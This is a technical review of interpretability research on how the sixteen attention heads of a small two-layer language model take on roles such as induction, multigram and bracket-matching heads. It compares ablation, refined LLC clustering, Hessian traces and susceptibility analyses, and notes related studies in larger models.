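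Xu then ablated groups of the heads that had dropped out. Some had become attention sinks, which attend to the first token whatever the text, and induction no longer depended on them. Others had become duplicate-token heads, which attend to earlier copies of the current token, and induction still depended on them. An attention score would have excluded both kinds from the induction circuit.

The heads that perform a task can also change while the overall mechanism stays the same. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) follows the heads that help Pythia models make verbs agree with their subjects in number. In the billion-parameter model, two heads in layer 15 do almost all of this early in training, but by step 18,000 a head in layer 13 is the most important. No model has the same top three heads at steps 2,000 and 143,000. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across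 Training and Scale* checks separately whether the model still follows the same algorithm when heads join or leave a circuit. Nobody has checked this for "ago" in the two-layer model, where the new head could be using a different cue.

It is unclear how much these changes depend on model size. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) reports that heads often switch back and forth between inactive and specialised in a model whose number of active heads grows from 113 to 423 during training, while heads with a general role are more stable. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), however, finds that the induction heads of a model with 14 million parameters keep their function throughout training, and suggests that circuits in small models are relatively fixed. The two-layer model is even smaller, but several of its heads change role. The results are compatible if heads in small models change role mainly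 before they become induction heads. The induction heads 1:6 and 1:7, for example, helped with simple multigrams at step 8,500.

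## Heads with a mixed or unclear role at the end of training

Several heads remain hard to classify at step 50,000. Some seem to do more than one job. Others fit none of the types, or a test responds to something other than the job they do. Head 0:5 has the least certain role.

### Head 0:5

Head 0:5 is easy to classify by attention alone, because it attends almost entirely to the current token. Its role is less clear from ablation. Wang and colleagues find that the tokens most affected by ablating it, seen in context, look like several kinds of n-gram and potentially also Dyck patterns, and they say that they don't yet fully understand its role. Involvement with brackets would be surprising, since 0:5 doesn't attend to the opening bracket.

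The architecture limits what a current-token head can do. Suppose that 0:5 attended only to the current token, and leave out biases and layer normalisation. It would then add $W_OW_Vx_k$ to the stream, where $x_k$ is the embedding of the current token. With this head included, all later components would read

$$(I+W_OW_V)\,x_k+\text{the outputs of the other first-layer heads}$$

A perfect current-token head adds a vector that depends only on the current token, so the vector contains no information about earlier tokens. On its own, it could only adjust bigram predictions. The embedding matrix could make nearly the same adjustment if the other first-layer heads changed their weights to match, so the head would add very little to what the model can do without it.

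Yet each of the four training runs ended with exactly one current-token head, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Such a head may form because training can adjust a single head more easily than an embedding matrix that every other component already depends on. Or the small share of its attention on other positions may matter. For example, 0:5 might attend partly to earlier copies of the current token, as some self-attending heads did in the causal-scrubbing study.

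There are also two reasons why n-grams could appear on the list for 0:5 even if the head stores none.

- Since 0:5 attends to the current token, any adjacent pair that occurs twice passes the n-gram test. Passing is therefore only evidence of an effect on bigrams.
- All second-layer heads read what 0:5 writes. To complete P/y/th/on, a second-layer head might attend from "th" to "P", and its key at "P" includes the output of 0:5 there. Ablating 0:5 could then move attention away from "P" and make "on" less likely.

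The effect on second-layer heads could also explain the brackets, since 1:5 has to find the opening item. The strong composition between 0:5 and the second-layer multigram heads in LM4 fits this account, but the composition had fallen again by the end of training, when Wang and colleagues assigned the labels. Path patching, which they used on the inputs of 1:5, could settle the question by showing how much of the rise in loss after ablating 0:5 goes through the second layer and how much is a direct effect on the predictions.

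Wang and colleagues say that head 0:5 is easier to distinguish by its weight-refined LLC (wrLLC) than by ablation. Their clusters only partly support this. In nine of the sixteen first-layer clusterings, 0:5 is alone in its cluster, and in the other seven it is grouped with one or both previous-token heads. It never shares a cluster with a multigram head. The wrLLC curves are therefore good evidence against the multigram label that its tokens in context would suggest, but weaker evidence that 0:5 differs from the previous-token heads.

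The advantage of the wrLLC is also uncertain because head 0:5 stands out in the ablation scores too, especially with resampling. This makes sense for a head whose output identifies the current token. Mean ablation replaces that output with an average vector, but resampling replaces it with the vector for an unrelated token, so the second layer receives misleading information at almost every position.

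The label "current-token head" describes where 0:5 attends but not what it contributes. None of the four patterns in the token analysis fits a head that works mainly by changing what other heads read. A label such as "support head" might be more accurate, and Baker and colleagues count 0:5 as part of the induction circuit, but there is little direct evidence for any such role.

### Heads 1:6 and 1:7

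All the methods classify 1:6 and 1:7 as induction heads, and their final wrLLCs on the Pile are nearly identical. The heads differ on code, in when they develop, and in their ablation curves.

Head 1:6 has a much higher refined LLC on code than head 1:7. Wang and colleagues predicted from this that 1:6 specialises in the induction patterns common in code, and checked the prediction by reading tokens in context for both heads. The examples for 1:6 more often involve punctuation, special characters and other syntax, while those for 1:7 are closer to ordinary language. Their table therefore lists 1:6 as "Induction (Code)".

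The result is stronger because the prediction came from the LLC and the check from ablation. However, the check consists of reading examples, and Wang and colleagues give no count. The automatic procedure can't help, because it has only one category for induction patterns. A simple measure would be the share of these predictions in which the next token contains no letters. Wang and colleagues published the full lists of tokens in context, so other researchers could calculate it without training or ablating anything.

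The specialisation may also explain why 1:6 is less distinct in the ablation scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1:6 lowers the loss by 0.4 on the 5% of text where it is active, and 1:7 lowers it by 0.1 on 60% of text. Their ablation scores are then 0.02 and 0.06, although 1:6 lowers the loss four times as much where it is active. The comparison between wrLLC and ablation was uneven, because the LLC analysis measured each head separately on code and the ablation analysis did not. Ablating both heads on GitHub code would make the comparison fairer and test the specialisation directly.

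The second difference is timing. The refined LLC of 1:6 on code reaches its inflection point and its peak several thousand steps later than that of 1:7. To find out whether the heads really form at different times, Wang and colleagues used the in-context-learning (ICL) score, which is the average loss at the 500th token of a text minus the average loss at the 50th:

$$\mathrm{ICL}(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(c_{i,500}(w)-c_{i,50}(w)\right)$$

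Researchers mean-ablated one induction head at checkpoints throughout training and computed the in-context learning score for the rest of the model. A more negative score means that the model benefits more from the earlier text. If the score still falls during training with head 1:7 ablated, the remaining induction head, 1:6, has probably formed.

| Step | Intact model | 1:6 removed | 1:7 removed |
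|---|---|---|---|
| 8,500 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 12,000 | −0.14 | −0.13 | −0.06 |
| 17,000 | −0.20 | −0.15 | −0.13 |

At step 12,000, the model does almost as well without head 1:6 but loses nearly all its improvement from context without head 1:7, so only 1:7 has formed. By step 17,000, the model benefits from context even without 1:7, which suggests that 1:6 is now working.

In the experiment, the score with 1:7 removed drops at about the time the refined LLC of 1:6 on code peaks. The score with 1:6 removed drops earlier, when the refined LLC of 1:7 on code peaks. Wang and colleagues also estimated a refined LLC for the weights of both heads together, which peaks on code when the intact model's score stops dropping.

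This is one of the better tests in the paper because the two measures are so different. The first depends on random changes to a head's weights, and the second on how well the model predicts when the other head is removed. Removing one of these heads also can't change the other's output, since both are in the last layer. But the match in timing was judged by eye from a few curves. The ICL score also includes every other way the model benefits from context, so a curve with both heads removed would be a useful baseline. The test confirms only that the heads formed at different times, and has no bearing on whether 1:6 specialises in code.

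The two differences could have the same cause. If 1:7 formed first and already predicted most repetitions in ordinary text, the loss left for 1:6 to reduce would have come disproportionately from patterns that 1:7 predicted badly, such as repeated syntax. This explanation is speculative, and training doesn't always produce the split, since two of the four runs ended with a single induction head. Seed 4 also has two induction heads, 1:1 and 1:3, so comparing their refined LLCs on code would show whether the split recurs.

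Shape-based K-means is the only clustering algorithm that never separates 1:6 from 1:7, probably because it discounts height and timing, the two ways in which their curves differ. The induction label is correct for both heads but too broad to distinguish them.

### Head 1:3

Dyck patterns explain 43.2% of the tokens in context for 1:3, and skip n-grams explain another 32.6%. The larger share makes 1:3 a Dyck head. It predicts the second half of split constructions such as "neither … nor", as well as one variant of quotation marks. Its skip n-grams include the full stops in abbreviations such as "N.A.S.A." (The sentence about abbreviations names head 0:3, but its heading and the table of labels both say 1:3, so this is probably a typing error.)

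Dyck patterns are themselves skip n-grams, so the two shares are less separate than they look. Together, they explain 75.8% of the head's tokens in context.

Wang and colleagues give two reasons for keeping phrasal verbs such as "keep … safe" out of the Dyck category. A Dyck pattern typically needs its closing item, whereas a phrasal verb is often grammatical without its second part. Dyck patterns also depend mainly on syntax, while phrasal verbs depend on particular words. They concede that comparatives and superlatives are sometimes exceptions: "the most expensive film ever" is still grammatical without "ever", yet "most … ever" counts as a Dyck pattern.

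This matters for 1:3 because superlatives are one of the patterns it specialises in. Of its 1,000 tokens in context, 432 count as Dyck patterns and 326 as skip n-grams. Moving 54 superlatives to the skip n-grams would change the counts to 378 and 380, and 1:3 would lose its Dyck label. Wang and colleagues also name other constructions that they didn't analyse, including "as … as", "if … then" and "so … that". Adding these to the list would instead increase the Dyck share if any of them appear among the remaining 24.2% of tokens in context.

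Like 1:5, head 1:3 attends mainly to the opening item that the next token closes. It seems to find an earlier word or symbol that doesn't yet have its partner and raise that partner's score. A single mechanism could therefore handle the pairs on every list.

The refined LLC curves mostly agree with the Dyck label for head 1:3. Heads 1:3 and 1:5 share a cluster in fourteen of the sixteen second-layer clusterings. The other two, shape-based K-means with four and five clusters, group 1:3 with 1:1 instead. Head 1:1 also has a large share of skip n-grams (37.5%), so these two groupings may reflect the skip n-grams in 1:3.

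With zero ablation, the score of 1:3 has a local peak at the boundary between LM2 and LM3 that doesn't appear with mean or resampling ablation. Zero ablation also removes a head's average output, so the peak may occur because the rest of the model had come to depend on a roughly constant output from 1:3. If so, the peak is weak evidence about which predictions 1:3 helps with. It also occurs around step 6,500, so it doesn't affect the label at the end of training.

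### Head 1:4

The paper's descriptions of head 1:4 are inconsistent. The table of labels lists it under n-grams, especially those in news articles. The section on skip n-grams describes it as the one remaining head that is primarily involved in skip n-grams, which explain 43.6% of its tokens in context. The section on n-grams then includes it among the heads that are "almost entirely focused on n-grams", which can't be right if n-grams explain at most 56.4% of those tokens.

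Head 1:4 has varied skip n-grams, including phrasal verbs and set phrases ("accused … of", "asked … whether", "turn … into"), verbs with their usual objects ("solve … problems"), and parts of web and email addresses, such as "://" followed later by "/". Its n-grams include "Associated Press" and "spokeswoman". It also predicts words that follow a quotation, such as "said" or "says".

The distinction between n-grams and skip n-grams may not mean much for such a head. Position vectors don't enter the values in this model, so once the head attends to "asked", what it copies doesn't directly depend on how far back "asked" is. The same output can raise the score of "whether" in "asked whether" and in "asked the minister whether". The procedure might still count the first as an n-gram and the second as a skip n-gram, because the words between "asked" and "whether" vary from one example to the next.

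The balance between n-grams and skip n-grams also depends on the procedure. Testing for skip n-grams first raises their share, and the incomplete list of phrasal verbs lowers it. The skip n-gram share for head 1:4 therefore depends partly on how many of that head's phrases Wang and colleagues noticed when compiling the list.

The predictions are more coherent when sorted by subject instead. "Accused … of", "asked … whether", "said" after a quotation, "spokeswoman" and "Associated Press" are all typical of news reports. Head 1:4 could therefore mainly predict phrases from news reports, both with and without gaps, though the parts of web addresses don't fit this description well. Baker and colleagues also find its role unclear.

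Head 1:4 is a multigram head under every version of its label, so the contradiction affects only the finer divisions within that type, not the comparison of the four types with the clusters.

### The unexplained split among the multigram heads

With four clusters, every algorithm separates heads 1:0 and 1:4 from heads 1:1 and 1:2. This division has no agreed explanation, and the tokens in context show no obvious difference between the two pairs.

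The pairs are fairly stable. Heads 1:0 and 1:4 share a cluster in all sixteen second-layer clusterings, and 1:1 and 1:2 do so in fourteen. The shape-based algorithm also keeps 1:0 and 1:4 together, so their curves are similar in more than height. But all sixteen clusterings use the same estimates, so any sampling error that distorted a curve would have affected all four algorithms.

When Ward's method goes from four clusters to three, it merges heads 1:1 and 1:2 with the Dyck (bracket) heads and keeps 1:0 and 1:4 together in a separate cluster. By this measure, 1:1 and 1:2 develop more like the Dyck heads than like the other two n-gram heads.

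Neither the share of skip n-grams nor the number of distinct multigrams in the token analysis separates the pairs. The two heads with large shares of skip n-grams, 1:4 and 1:1, belong to different pairs. The order of the heads from fewest to most distinct multigrams is 1:2, 1:4, 1:1, 1:0, which doesn't group them by pair.

The descriptions of the individual heads suggest a third explanation, that 1:1 and 1:2 deal partly with layout, and 1:0 and 1:4 with the vocabulary of formal prose. Wang and colleagues report that 1:1 and 1:2 both predict runs of spaces and newlines, and the tokens that follow them, in texts with a double space after each full stop. Head 1:0 specialises in prices, time spans ending in "ago" and words from historical or legal texts, and 1:4 in phrases from the news.

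If this is right, the GitHub half of the clustering data could have produced the split. Code is full of spaces and newlines but contains few phrases from news or legal texts, so the values of 1:1 and 1:2 should fall less on code than those of 1:0 and 1:4. Comparing the four drops would test this, as would clustering the heads again with only the Pile values. A test is needed because the descriptions are broad enough to support other pairings, such as 1:2 with 1:4, which both help with dates.

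The other training runs give some evidence that the split isn't peculiar to one model. With three clusters based on curve shape, the heads matched to the cluster of 1:0 and 1:4 are 1:3 and 1:4 in seed 2; 1:1, 1:4 and 1:7 in seed 3; and 1:0 and 1:2 in seed 4. Curves of this general shape seem to recur, although some of the matches may be poor. Reading the tokens in context for these seven heads would show whether they also specialise in news and historical phrases.

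### The disputed heads by method

The table gives each method's result for the disputed heads at the end of training, including 0:0 and 0:7, whose roles change during training. The column on refined LLC curves shows how often heads share a cluster in the sixteen clusterings of their layer.

| Head | Attention | Tokens in context | Ablation score | Refined LLC curves | Main source of the trouble |
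|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:5 | Current token | n-grams, perhaps Dyck patterns | Peaks in LM4, most visibly with resampling | Alone in 9, with previous-token heads in 7 | Head not understood; no category for indirect effects |
| 1:6 | Induction | Induction, especially code and punctuation | Less distinct than 1:7 | With 1:7 in 13; higher than 1:7 on code | Label too broad |
| 1:7 | Induction | Induction, especially ordinary language | Clear rise in LM4 | With 1:6 in 13; peaks earlier on code | Label too broad |
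| 1:3 | Opening item of a pair | 43.2% Dyck, 32.6% skip n-grams | Extra peak with zero ablation only | With 1:5 in 14 | Overlapping categories |
| 1:4 | No typical position | 43.6% skip n-grams; also n-grams | No distinctive feature | With 1:0 in 16 | Overlapping categories; contradictory text |
| 1:1 and 1:2, against 1:0 and 1:4 | No typical position | No clear difference between the pairs | No distinctive feature | 1:1 with 1:2 in 14; 1:0 with 1:4 in 16 | Unknown; possibly the use of code in the clustering |
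| 0:0 | No typical position by the end | n-grams | Unusual until LM5 | With another multigram head in 15 | One label for a changing role |
| 0:7 | Widely spread | 23.4% Dyck by the automatic tests, more by hand | No distinctive feature | Alone or only with 0:6 in 10 | Automatic tests miss many cases; changing role |

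## What other measures say about the same heads

Clustering by refined LLC curves mostly separates head 0:5 from the multigram heads, although its tokens in context look like n-grams. It usually groups 1:6 with the other induction head, 1:7, although the ablation scores for 1:6 make it look less like an induction head. Researchers have applied two further measures to all sixteen heads of the same model, and each could support either the clusters or the ablation results on these points.

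### The Hessian trace

The Hessian of a loss is the matrix of its second derivatives, and the trace is the sum of that matrix's diagonal entries. For one attention head, the trace sums the curvature of the loss along each of the head's 32,768 weights while the rest of the model stays fixed.

The full matrix $H$ for one head would have about a billion entries, so Wang and colleagues estimated its trace without computing the whole matrix. They drew a vector $v$ whose entries are randomly +1 or −1 and computed $v^\top Hv$, which is fast with automatic differentiation. This product equals the trace plus off-diagonal terms with random signs, which average out over many draws. They used 50 such vectors and 100 samples of text.

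In the first layer, the resulting curves partly separate the types. The curve of the current-token head 0:5 can be distinguished by its height alone. The curves of the previous-token heads 0:1 and 0:4 plateau until the heads' composition with the induction heads is strongest, and those of the multigram heads all peak around the end of LM2 or LM3. The second layer is more ambiguous. Head 1:7 peaks later than the others, but Wang and colleagues say 1:6 could plausibly be grouped with the multigram heads.

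The trace therefore matches the clusters on 0:5 and the ablation scores on 1:6. Neither result is strong, because the curves are noisy and Wang and colleagues judged them by eye. They couldn't tell whether a second peak in the curve for 1:6 was a real event, the end of a plateau or an artifact. The traces on GitHub code were too noisy to be conclusive, so they can't be used for comparison on the kind of data where the refined LLC best separates 1:6 from the multigram heads.

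The trace and the LLC estimates should agree somewhat, because the ideal estimate for a single weight grows with the curvature of its loss until it levels off near 1/2. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives a formula that extends this to all the weights of a component. With the settings used for the two-layer model, a head's estimate is about 0.075 times its trace if the curvature is well below 7 in every direction. A direction with higher curvature adds at most 1/2 to the estimate, however much it adds to the trace. For example, a head with one direction of curvature 1,000 has the same trace as a head with a thousand directions of curvature 1, but their estimates are 0.5 and 65.

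Wang and colleagues argue that agreement between the Hessian trace and the LLC estimate is meaningful because the trace uses second derivatives at one point, while the LLC estimate uses first derivatives at many nearby points, so the same numerical error is less likely to affect both. But both describe the same loss surface, and for shallow directions they measure almost the same property of it. The Hessian trace is therefore a good check on the sampler but a weaker check on whether complexity is what distinguishes the head types.

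### How susceptibilities work

Susceptibilities add information about which tokens a head responds to. Baker and colleagues start by mixing a little of another kind of text, $q'$, into the training distribution $q$:

$$q_h=(1-h)\,q+h\,q'$$

For a head $C$, let $\phi_C$ be the rise in average loss when only that head's weights move away from their trained values. The susceptibility is the rate at which the expected rise changes as $h$ increases from zero:

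$$\chi=\frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\langle\phi_C\rangle_h\Big|_{h=0}=-\mathrm{Cov}\left(\phi_C,\Delta L\right)$$

The angle brackets denote an average over the local Gibbs posterior, and $\Delta L$ is the loss on $q'$ minus the loss on $q$. The second equality removes the need to sample again for the mixed data. Adding some of $q'$ multiplies the probability of each weight setting by $e^{-n\beta h\Delta L}$, so settings with a higher $\Delta L$ count for less. If these settings also have a high $\phi_C$, the average of $\phi_C$ falls, and the covariance measures how fast.

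We get a value for one token $y$ after a context $x$ by replacing the loss on $q'$ with $\ell_{xy}$, the loss on that token. The table shows an invented example with four sampled settings of a head's weights.

| Setting | Rise in average loss | Token 1: its loss minus the average loss | Token 2: its loss minus the average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
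| 4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Susceptibility | | −0.025 | +0.0125 |

Changes that damage the head's contribution most also make token 1 hardest to predict, so the susceptibility for token 1 is negative. Baker and colleagues call this expression, meaning the head helps predict the token. Token 2 becomes easier to predict as the head gets worse, which they call suppression.

### Grouping the heads by their responses

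Baker and colleagues computed these values near the end of training for 20,000 tokens sampled from each of a range of datasets, including code, patents, legal opinions and e-mails. For each layer, they made a table with a row for each token and a column for each head. They then standardised the columns and applied principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of columns that account for the most variation.

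| Component | Share of variance, first layer | Share of variance, second layer | Tokens that stand out | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.34% | 99.14% | Word endings, induction patterns and closing brackets, against word starts and spaces | All, about equally |
| 2 | 1.83% | 0.39% | Word endings, against induction patterns | 0:1, 0:4, 0:5, 1:6 and 1:7, against the rest |
| 3 | 0.73% | 0.11% | Closing brackets, with other patterns that differ by layer | Five heads, including 0:7, 1:3, 1:4 and 1:5 |

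The second component divides the heads much as the two-cluster solutions did. In the second layer, three of the four clustering algorithms separated {6,7} from the other heads. In the first layer, the figure legends of Wang and colleagues list {1,4,5} as a cluster for all four algorithms. The paper's text adds the multigram head 0:0 to that cluster, but the component groups 0:0 with the other multigram heads. The component therefore supports the clusters on both disputed heads, grouping 0:5 with the previous-token heads and 1:6 with 1:7.

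Baker and colleagues describe the five heads as the induction circuit. Hoogland and colleagues' original account of the circuit included only 0:1 and 0:4 from the first layer, so including 0:5 is a newer claim. The second component gives this claim limited support. When the first component has positive loadings on every head, the second must have both positive and negative ones, so each head falls on one side or the other regardless of its function. The position of 0:5 shows that it responds more like the previous-token heads than the multigram heads, but not that it helps with induction.

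In another part of the same analysis, head 1:6 falls between 1:7 and the multigram heads, as it does in the ablation scores and the Hessian trace. On patent texts, the susceptibilities of the second-layer multigram heads are higher on induction patterns than on tokens in general. Those of 1:6 are also higher, by a smaller but still significant amount.

The third component includes the three heads that ablation identified as Dyck heads, but also head 1:4. That head shared a cluster with 1:0 in every clustering and was never grouped with the Dyck heads when there were four or more clusters. Baker and colleagues suggest that phrases such as "://" followed later by "/" are brackets in a wider sense, but say the component might reflect patterns other than brackets. Of the three components, only this one bears on subdivisions of the multigram type, and it matches the ablation labels loosely.

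### How much a small component can show

Because the loadings are nearly uniform, the size of the first component measures how similar the heads' responses are. Its share of the variance is $(1+7\rho)/8$, where $\rho$ is the average correlation between two heads of a layer. The published shares give a $\rho$ of about 0.95 in the first layer and 0.99 in the second. Any difference between head types must come from the small remaining variance.

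The second component accounts for 39% of the remaining variance in the first layer and 45% in the second, well above the 14% that each of the seven remaining components would have in an even split. The third accounts for 16% and 13%, close to an even share, so the bracket grouping could easily depend on details of the data or the sampler.

Baker and colleagues repeated the analysis with ten independent draws of 20,000 tokens per dataset. The loadings varied little, so they are not an accident of which tokens were drawn. The repetition is a weaker check on the sampler, because a random error in one head's sampling run can affect that head's results on all tokens and would then appear in every draw.

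The other training runs are better evidence. Baker and colleagues report that the second component has positive loadings on the induction circuit in all four models, including seed 3, where Wang and colleagues' clusters did not isolate the current-token head. There are 127 ways to divide eight heads into two groups, so random errors would be very unlikely to produce the same functional groups in both layers of four models. This test was easier than the one used for the clusters, because the components were fitted to each model separately and nothing had to carry over from seed 1.

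The first component may also be larger than the heads' behaviour warrants. The covariance contains an average of the token's loss, and Baker and colleagues take this average from a sampling run in which all the model's weights vary, while the other averages come from a run that varies only the head's weights. (This follows from their definition, which makes the restriction to one head part of $\phi_C$.) If we write $g=\ell_{xy}-L$, their estimate becomes

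$$\hat\chi=-\mathrm{Cov}_C(\phi_C,g)+\langle\phi_C\rangle_C\left(\langle g\rangle_{\text{all}}-\langle g\rangle_C\right)$$

The subscript $C$ marks the run for one head, and "all" marks the run for the whole model. The worked example above contains only the first term. In the second term, $\langle g\rangle_{\text{all}}$ is the same for every head. It could dominate, because random changes to all 3.4 million weights probably damage predictions much more than changes to one head. The other factor, $\langle\phi_C\rangle_C$, differs between heads, but standardising the columns removes it. If $\langle g\rangle_{\text{all}}$ did dominate, the heads would look almost identical even if they did quite different things.

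The tokens in the first component fit this explanation. Word endings, repeated sequences and closing brackets are often easy for the trained model, so their loss has the most room to rise when all the weights change. If the explanation is right, the 0.39% understates how much the second-layer heads differ, and many positive values reflect tokens that the whole model predicts well, with no head opposing those predictions. Recomputing the estimate with $\langle g\rangle_C$ in place of $\langle g\rangle_{\text{all}}$ would test this.

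A first component shared by all heads would also help to explain why susceptibilities and ablation hardly correlate token by token, because such a component can't match the effect of removing one head. Baker and colleagues made this comparison for heads 0:0 and 1:2 on code and mathematics problems, using zero ablation. It would be fairer to compare the two measures after subtracting the first component, and to include the induction heads, for which ablation gives some of its clearest results.

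Susceptibilities are not independent of the refined LLC either. The average of $\phi_C$, multiplied by $n\beta$, is the head's estimated weight-refined LLC, and both papers use SGLD with the same step size and temperature. A sampling error for one head could therefore distort both results. But the clusters use the height and shape of curves over the whole of training, while the components use differences between tokens at a single checkpoint, after standardisation has removed differences in scale. Their agreement is evidence that the grouping doesn't depend on one way of processing the samples.

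### Susceptibilities over the course of training

Baker and colleagues also computed each head's overall susceptibility to every dataset at 29 checkpoints, and analysed all sixteen heads together. The first component again covers all the heads, but it explains only 85.78% of the variance. The second explains 10.76%, a much larger share than in the token analysis, and separates the second-layer multigram heads, 1:0 to 1:5, from the induction heads. The larger share makes the division in the second layer more convincing.

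The first-layer heads don't divide by type in this analysis. The second component loads strongly on the previous-token head 0:1, and Baker and colleagues don't mention 0:4. Head 0:1 may stand out partly because of how it handles the space token, which the previous-token label doesn't describe. On code, where spaces make up about a quarter of the tokens sampled, its average susceptibility to spaces is −1.89, against −1.49 for head 0:0.

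The third component, which explains 1.63% of the variance, has strong loadings of one sign on 0:0 and 0:5 and of the opposite sign on 0:2, 0:7 and both induction heads. The text of Wang and colleagues also puts 0:0 and 0:5 together when there are two clusters, but their figure legends never do. The pairing also fits the ablation scores, where both heads stand out for much of training. It may reflect the early role of 0:0, since the data include the period when that head attended to spaces. The figure caption groups the bracket head 1:5 with the induction heads, as dynamic time warping also did.

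### Tests in other models

No group outside Timaeus, the research organisation to which most of both papers' authors belong, appears to have repeated the clustering or tested the head groups in this model. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), a later paper on susceptibilities, cites the link between induction patterns and the induction circuit as an established result for very small models, but doesn't test it again. Other recent work examines parts of the argument in different models.

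Whether the LLC changes when heads take on different jobs is easier to study in a model whose solution is known. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained a one-layer attention-only transformer with two heads to sort lists of ten numbers between 0 and 50. To output the next number, a head has to attend to the smallest number in the list that is larger than the current one, and copy it. They determined which numbers each head copies by multiplying its value and output matrices with the embedding and unembedding matrices, without using ablation or the LLC.

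In roughly the first hundred training steps, the loss fell steeply and the whole model's LLC rose. Both then levelled off while the two heads copied overlapping ranges of numbers. Later the heads divided the numbers between them, each taking its own contiguous ranges, and the LLC fell. This division also appeared without weight decay, a penalty on large weights that researchers often credit with simplifying solutions.

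When the average gap between numbers in the training lists was about 2.2 instead of 4.7, the heads specialised differently. One copied numbers, and the other lowered the scores of the numbers it attended to. Urdshals and Urdshals consider this solution, too, simpler than having both heads cover the same range. The two heads had the same architecture and training, so the data determined which specialisation emerged, much as Wang and colleagues suppose for code and head 1:6.

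The result supports the idea that a falling LLC can accompany specialisation, and specialisation could also explain why the refined LLCs of the two-layer model's multigram heads fall after LM2. It doesn't show that one causes the other. The same researchers saw a somewhat weaker fall in a model with only one head, which has no other head to divide the work with. They measured the whole model's LLC, so the experiment doesn't test whether curves for individual heads sort them into types. One of the two authors is at Timaeus, so this isn't fully independent evidence.

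Ji and colleagues, at the University of California, Los Angeles, come closer to an outside test. They compared the shape of the loss around each component of Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter model, with how interventions affect bracket matching. They first used interventions alone to identify a five-stage bracket circuit, then measured the Fisher information, which is closely related to the Hessian, for all 144 attention heads and MLPs at 154 checkpoints.

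Changes in a component's Fisher trace between neighbouring checkpoints correlated with changes in its causal effect (median partial rank correlation 0.51), but most of this correlation came from a trend shared across the whole model. A count of tightly constrained directions, which is closer to what the LLC measures, provided information specific to each component and followed causal changes across the model, but it did not follow the growth of a circuit component that had already formed. This suggests that curvature and ablation are related in larger models too, but that a component's curvature over time is a poor indicator of its role until the common trend is removed.

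Ji and colleagues also criticise how LLC estimates are usually made. In Pythia-1B, the standard localisation lets SGLD move each weight by several times its own size, which changes the model's predictions. With a localisation strong enough to prevent this, the samples reflect only the prior, the Gaussian term that holds the weights in place, and not the loss. The same problem could arise in the two-layer model. With Wang and colleagues' settings, a weight in a flat direction varies with a standard deviation of about 0.07, and whether that is small depends on the size of the trained weights. Measuring how much the predictions change during sampling would show how local the estimates for the sixteen heads are.

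Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, trained small BERT models on datasets of different sizes and found that heads for syntactic relations emerge sharply once there is enough data. In a mathematical analysis of a simplified attention model, they also found that, with little data and weak regularisation, heads become different by fitting chance patterns in the sample before any of them learns a distinct feature. Heads can therefore differ without having different functions. The two-layer model saw 5 million texts once each, so this cause is less likely there, but it is still a reason to check unexplained divisions, such as the one separating 1:0 and 1:4 from 1:1 and 1:2, against what the heads do.
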